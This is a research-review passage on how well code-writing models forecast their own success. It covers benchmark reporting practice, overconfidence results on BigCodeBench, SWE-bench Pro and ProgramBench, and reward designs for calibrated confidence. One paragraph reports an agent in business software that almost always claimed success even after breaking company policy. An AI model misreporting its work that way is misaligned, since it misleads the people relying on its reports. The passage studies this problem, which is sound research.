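Running the benchmark's reference solutions can expose faulty tests, and running them on the machine used to evaluate the model also checks the environment. If a reference solution crashes there because a library is missing, a model's failure on that task is weak evidence about the model's ability. A copy of BigCodeBench's evaluator on Hugging Face saves the reference solutions' pass rate with each result, along with the prompt form, the task set and whether the calibrated setting was on. Publishing those fields would take almost no effort. BigCodeBench also lets users skip the reference check because some tests are flaky, so researchers should report whether they skipped it.

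Reports should also state the exact software version. *HERO* (2026), a study of prompt improvement, specifies the official BigCodeBench Docker image v0.2.1.post7 and states that it used the official code clean-up. For time and memory, Anthropic recommends specifying both the guaranteed amount and the limit at which the system kills a task. It also advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three points between agents unless their set-ups match.

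Readers also need to know which problems are in the denominator. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would have a pass rate of 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

The Qwen2.5-Coder report gives two different pass rates for its 7-billion-parameter chat model on LiveCodeBench problems from July to September 2024, 37.6% in the text and 18.2% in the table. *OpenCoder* also reports 37.6%, but for problems from May 2023 to September 2024, so the text of the Qwen report may pair the score for the longer period with the dates of the shorter one. A confidence of 0.4 would look almost perfectly calibrated against a pass rate of 37.6%, but it would be more than double a pass rate of 18.2%.

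## Whether newer models judge their own coding ability better

Much of the research on calibration for code uses small open models or models that are several generations old. One view is that self-assessment improves along with coding ability, so the older results will soon stop mattering. Another is that newer models mainly pass more often, which makes the same high confidence look better calibrated. Calibration error would fall under either view, so AUROC is more useful for telling which is right.

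### Forecasts before any code exists

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families forecast their success on every BigCodeBench task. They showed the model each task with instructions not to solve it, a warning that a failure after a positive prediction would be very costly, and a request for a single percentage. Each model attempted the tasks separately, so the forecasts test only whether a model can predict which tasks it can do.

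Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on MBPP, BigCodeBench and two tests of general knowledge. The Llama and GPT families showed no improvement with capability. In the Claude family, each more capable model was less overconfident than the one before it, and AUROC appeared to rise.

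Higher pass rates alone could explain the fall in Claude's overconfidence, so the rise in AUROC is stronger evidence that the newer models judge their own coding ability better. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, so Claude may have been catching up with them.

Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for models that normally think before they answer, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning on, a model could write the whole function in its hidden reasoning and then judge that code instead of forecasting whether it would succeed. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well these models judge their code in normal use, when they can draft and check a solution before stating how confident they are.

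### Nine contracts

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models use their forecasts sensibly and learn from failure. Each model received nine offers in a row, each to attempt one BigCodeBench task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation. They ran 512 sequences per model, designed so that the model could solve half of all the tasks.

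If a model accepts a share t of the tasks it can solve and a share f of those it can't, its expected profit per offer is

profit = 0.5 × t − 0.5 × f

A model that accepts every task earns nothing on average, and one that accepts only the tasks it can solve earns $0.50 per offer, or $4.50 over nine offers. A model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of the others earns $0.20 per offer. A model that ranks tasks equally well but forecasts much higher chances of success might accept nearly everything and earn almost nothing.

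Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet model. AUROC rose only slightly even in the models that improved, so most of their extra profit came from declining more offers.

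The models' choices were consistent with their own forecasts. Each model accepted nearly all offers above a certain confidence threshold and declined nearly all below it, and the threshold depended on its winnings so far. The models were also risk averse, since their thresholds for even bets were above 50%. But their forecasts were too high, still averaging more than 50% at the ninth offer although the models could solve only half the tasks.

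The prompt warned models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, so some of the learning may be obedience to that warning. Barkan and colleagues also drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so a model could do well just by knowing which tasks are hard for any model, without knowing its own abilities. The 193 probably include some tasks with faulty tests, which a model can't foresee from the description.

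### Forecasts during the work

In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks and updated their forecasts of success after every tool call, such as running a command. All ten were overconfident. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they failed, so their forecasts separated the two groups better early on than near the end.

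Four of the ten models were allowed to reason, and they forecast no better than the other six. This partly answers the question that the BigCodeBench experiment left open, though the result comes from a benchmark that OpenAI has since abandoned.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and a second copy, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance of success at several stages. The table shows the average estimates.

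| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Claude's estimates fall to 17%, below its true success rate, and then jump to 61% when it sees the finished patch. The drop is almost useless for predicting which attempts will fail, because the estimates for successful and failed attempts stay within about five points of each other throughout. One possible reason is that half-finished work looks unpromising whether or not it will succeed.

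This pattern is the opposite of the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models. In their experiment the model judged its own progress as it worked, whereas here a second copy read the record of an unfinished attempt it hadn't made. The tasks and models also differ, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Seeing the finished patch did not help the models rank their attempts. AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it was 0.62 before (interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after (0.46 to 0.70). With 22 to 35 successes per model, the intervals are too wide to establish a difference. A task about dark mode in the qutebrowser web browser shows how a patch might mislead a model. The model first estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting, then raised its estimate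 to 82% after seeing a plausible patch that turned out to fail.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a cause for this kind of overconfidence. Its agent worked in business software and almost always reported success, even when it had broken a company policy. Unlike broken code, a poor business decision usually produced no error message. Training that relies on error messages and tests may therefore teach a model to treat code that runs as a completed task.

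### Asking for bugs first

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. They tested this on another patch that failed, written for the Open Library website. Without the instruction, the model rated the patch a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance that it was correct. When told to look for bugs, it identified a later step that would still leave the new field out of the result, and its estimate was 25%.

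| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bugs first | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bugs first | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Skill, ordinary review | −0.76 | −2.8 | −0.83 |
| Skill, bugs first | −0.36 | −2.0 | −0.32 |

The skill scores, calculated from the reported Brier scores and success rates, are all well below zero, even after the search for bugs.

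For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search lowered estimates by about the same amount on good patches (0.11) and bad ones (0.12), so it improved calibration only because the estimates started too high. Platt scaling, which needs no second review, brought the ECE down to 0.01, but this slightly overstates the improvement. The curve was probably fitted to the same 100 results it was tested on, because even a forecast equal to the true long-run success rate would typically miss by about 0.04 on 100 new tasks. Since the estimates only weakly separated good patches from bad (AUROC 0.58), the scaling must also have moved most of them close to 35%.

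Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 on bad patches and 0.08 on good ones, and Gemini's fell by 0.18 and 0.05. For these two models, the search may have found real faults that rescaling could not, but neither difference is statistically significant. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

### Could broken tasks explain the gap?

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so the models may have succeeded more often than the tests recorded. If every broken task rejects all correct work and the models are equally good at broken and sound tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's recorded success rate of 35% implies a true rate of 0.35 / 0.7, or 50%. The table compares this with the far more generous assumption that the models solved every broken task and the tests rejected all those solutions.

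| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Equal success on broken and sound tasks | 50% | 31% | 39% |
| Every broken task solved | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Estimate for finished patches | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Even the first correction is probably too large, because the audit also counts tasks whose tests are too weak. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Excluding those tasks leaves about 25% of the benchmark with faults that could cause correct work to be rejected, which would put GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate at about 46%. The true rate could be even lower, because weak tests would also have passed some bad patches.

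Overconfidence therefore remains above 20 points after any reasonable correction for broken tasks. Claude's overconfidence nearly disappears only under the extreme assumption, which requires the model to have solved all of the broken tasks but fewer than 40% of the sound ones. Broken tasks also don't explain why confidence is so poor at ranking correct patches above incorrect ones. If the tests rejected 30% of GPT-5.2-Codex's correct patches at random, its true AUROC would be about 0.60, compared with the measured 0.58.

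The rapid rise in pass rates is a bigger reason for caution. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model whose average estimate stayed at 73% would look slightly underconfident at the new pass rate.

### Models from later in 2026

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studies whether agents can judge and control how long they work, but it also reports how agents using newer models scored their own work from 0 to 100. The tasks came from ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. The official score is based on hidden tests.

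Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average and scored themselves about 20 points too high. In a later run, Claude Opus 5 passed 97% and usually scored itself more than 10 points too low. Models that habitually scored themselves around 80 to 86 would produce both results. For example, Opus 5 gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The change from overconfidence to underconfidence is therefore weak evidence of better judgment, particularly since models were asked for the score in a separate message only in the later run.

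GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 82% of the tests in the same later run, consistently overrated its work, giving itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that passed fewer than half the tests. Both models lowered their self-scores to about 70 when rebuilding PHP, a large and widely used programming language, but they passed only 7% and 14.5% of the tests. These self-scores estimate the share of tests passed, not the chance of passing them all, so they can't be compared directly with ECE on BigCodeBench.

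*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, with two 9-billion-parameter models. The models forecast their success on two sets of tasks that involve running commands in a terminal. Each average forecast below is the sum of the pass rate and the reported overconfidence.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, easier set | 73% | 55% | 42% |
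| Average forecast, easier set | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Pass rate, harder set | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Average forecast, harder set | 77% | 56% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 is the least overconfident model on both sets. But on the easier set, the three forecasts are within nine points of each other while the pass rates differ by 31, so most of GLM's advantage there comes from solving more tasks. On one task, GLM and Qwen both forecast 88%, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

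Every model's average forecast fell on the harder set by nearly as much as its pass rate, so overconfidence grew by only two or three points. By contrast, the average token probability of the small code models hardly changed between MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. Forecasts therefore seem to reflect a benchmark's difficulty much better than token probabilities do, even though the forecasts are too high.

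Another part of *Blind Spots* gives the clearest sign that stronger models are better judges. All three models reviewed the same 32 attempts by Qwen at each task and picked the most promising one. On the easier set, Qwen's picks passed 54% of the time, Tmax's 55% and GLM's 65%, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect one. The judges' own pass rates can't produce this difference, because all three chose from the same attempts. However, the test compares a large model with small ones, and GLM was judging another model's work rather than its own.

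Outside coding, recent results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated on ConfidenceBench's questions. But in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems it expected to settle. It estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and settled 10%. A model that chooses its own problems tends to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random set.

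### Training a model to state accurate confidence

Developers can also train for calibration directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning on code, a model writes several programs for each problem and gets the same reward for those that pass whether it was sure or guessing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that such training causes overconfidence, because the model can maximize its reward by putting all its probability on a single answer that passes. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics this way, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

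*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts the answer's Brier score from this reward:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

Suppose a program has a 40% chance of passing. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its average reward is −0.09. If it states 0.4, its average reward is 0.16, the highest average possible for that program. A failing program never earns more than 0 and a passing program never earns less than 0, so the model can't gain by writing bad code and reporting low confidence in it.

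Ma and colleagues found that this combined reward can still reduce accuracy. In an overconfident model, the changes that make correct answers more likely also tend to raise confidence, so the two parts of the reward conflict. Their method rewards the program and the stated confidence separately. The confidence target combines that program's result with the share of the model's eight attempts that passed, which is a steadier signal than a single pass or fail.

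The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on the fifth release of LiveCodeBench and on HumanEval+.

| | Pass rate, LiveCodeBench | ECE | AUROC | Pass rate, HumanEval+ | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8% | 0.482 | 0.634 | 90.2% | 0.077 | 0.802 |
| Reward for passing only | 32.0% | 0.393 | 0.693 | 94.4% | 0.083 | 0.821 |
| Combined reward | 26.7% | 0.231 | 0.785 | 93.1% | 0.036 | 0.907 |
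| Separate rewards | 31.4% | 0.223 | 0.796 | 94.7% | 0.034 | 0.914 |

On LiveCodeBench, ordinary training lowered the ECE by 0.089 and raised the pass rate by almost exactly the same amount (0.092). The model's average confidence seems to have stayed near 0.71 while its programs improved. Training with separate rewards lowered the average confidence to about 0.54 at nearly the same pass rate and raised the AUROC by 0.10, so it changed the model's judgment as well as its programs. An ECE of 0.22 is still large. The HumanEval+ figures look better, but at a pass rate near 95%, the model fails only about nine of the 164 problems.

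Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out another weakness of stated confidence: trained models tend to use only a few numbers. With separate rewards, the model gave its highest confidence value to about half of its answers on code, so a team that wanted to accept only the safest quarter could not pick them out. Fan and colleagues instead reserve two special tokens, use their relative probability as the confidence, much like a normalized P(True), and train it directly against the results. This gave 932 usable cut-offs on code, compared with 10 for separate rewards. The most confident half of the programs was correct 88.5% of the time, versus 86.3% for separate rewards and 79.7% for ordinary training.

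The two studies reached conflicting results on the older methods. Separate rewards had a lower ECE than the combined reward on all three of Ma and colleagues' code benchmarks, but about twice the ECE in Fan and colleagues' tests (0.153 against 0.075). The two teams used different training problems, and each found its own method to be the best. The results suggest that rewarding accurate confidence helps, but they do not show that any one version is best.

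The benefit also shrinks when models are tested on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on. When Fan and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on code, models trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.228, three times as high as after training on code. With separate rewards, the ECE rose to 0.330, slightly worse than after ordinary training on mathematics.

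A model trained to predict its own success may be learning which problems are hard rather than which of its answers are wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested for this with a small Qwen model that played text games and was rewarded for predicting at each step whether it would eventually succeed. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained model could tell from its first step which games it was likely to lose, but had much more trouble telling a winning attempt from a losing one at the same game. If the same holds for code, such training would help a team decide which tasks to give a model, but would be less useful for identifying which of several programs for the same task is broken.
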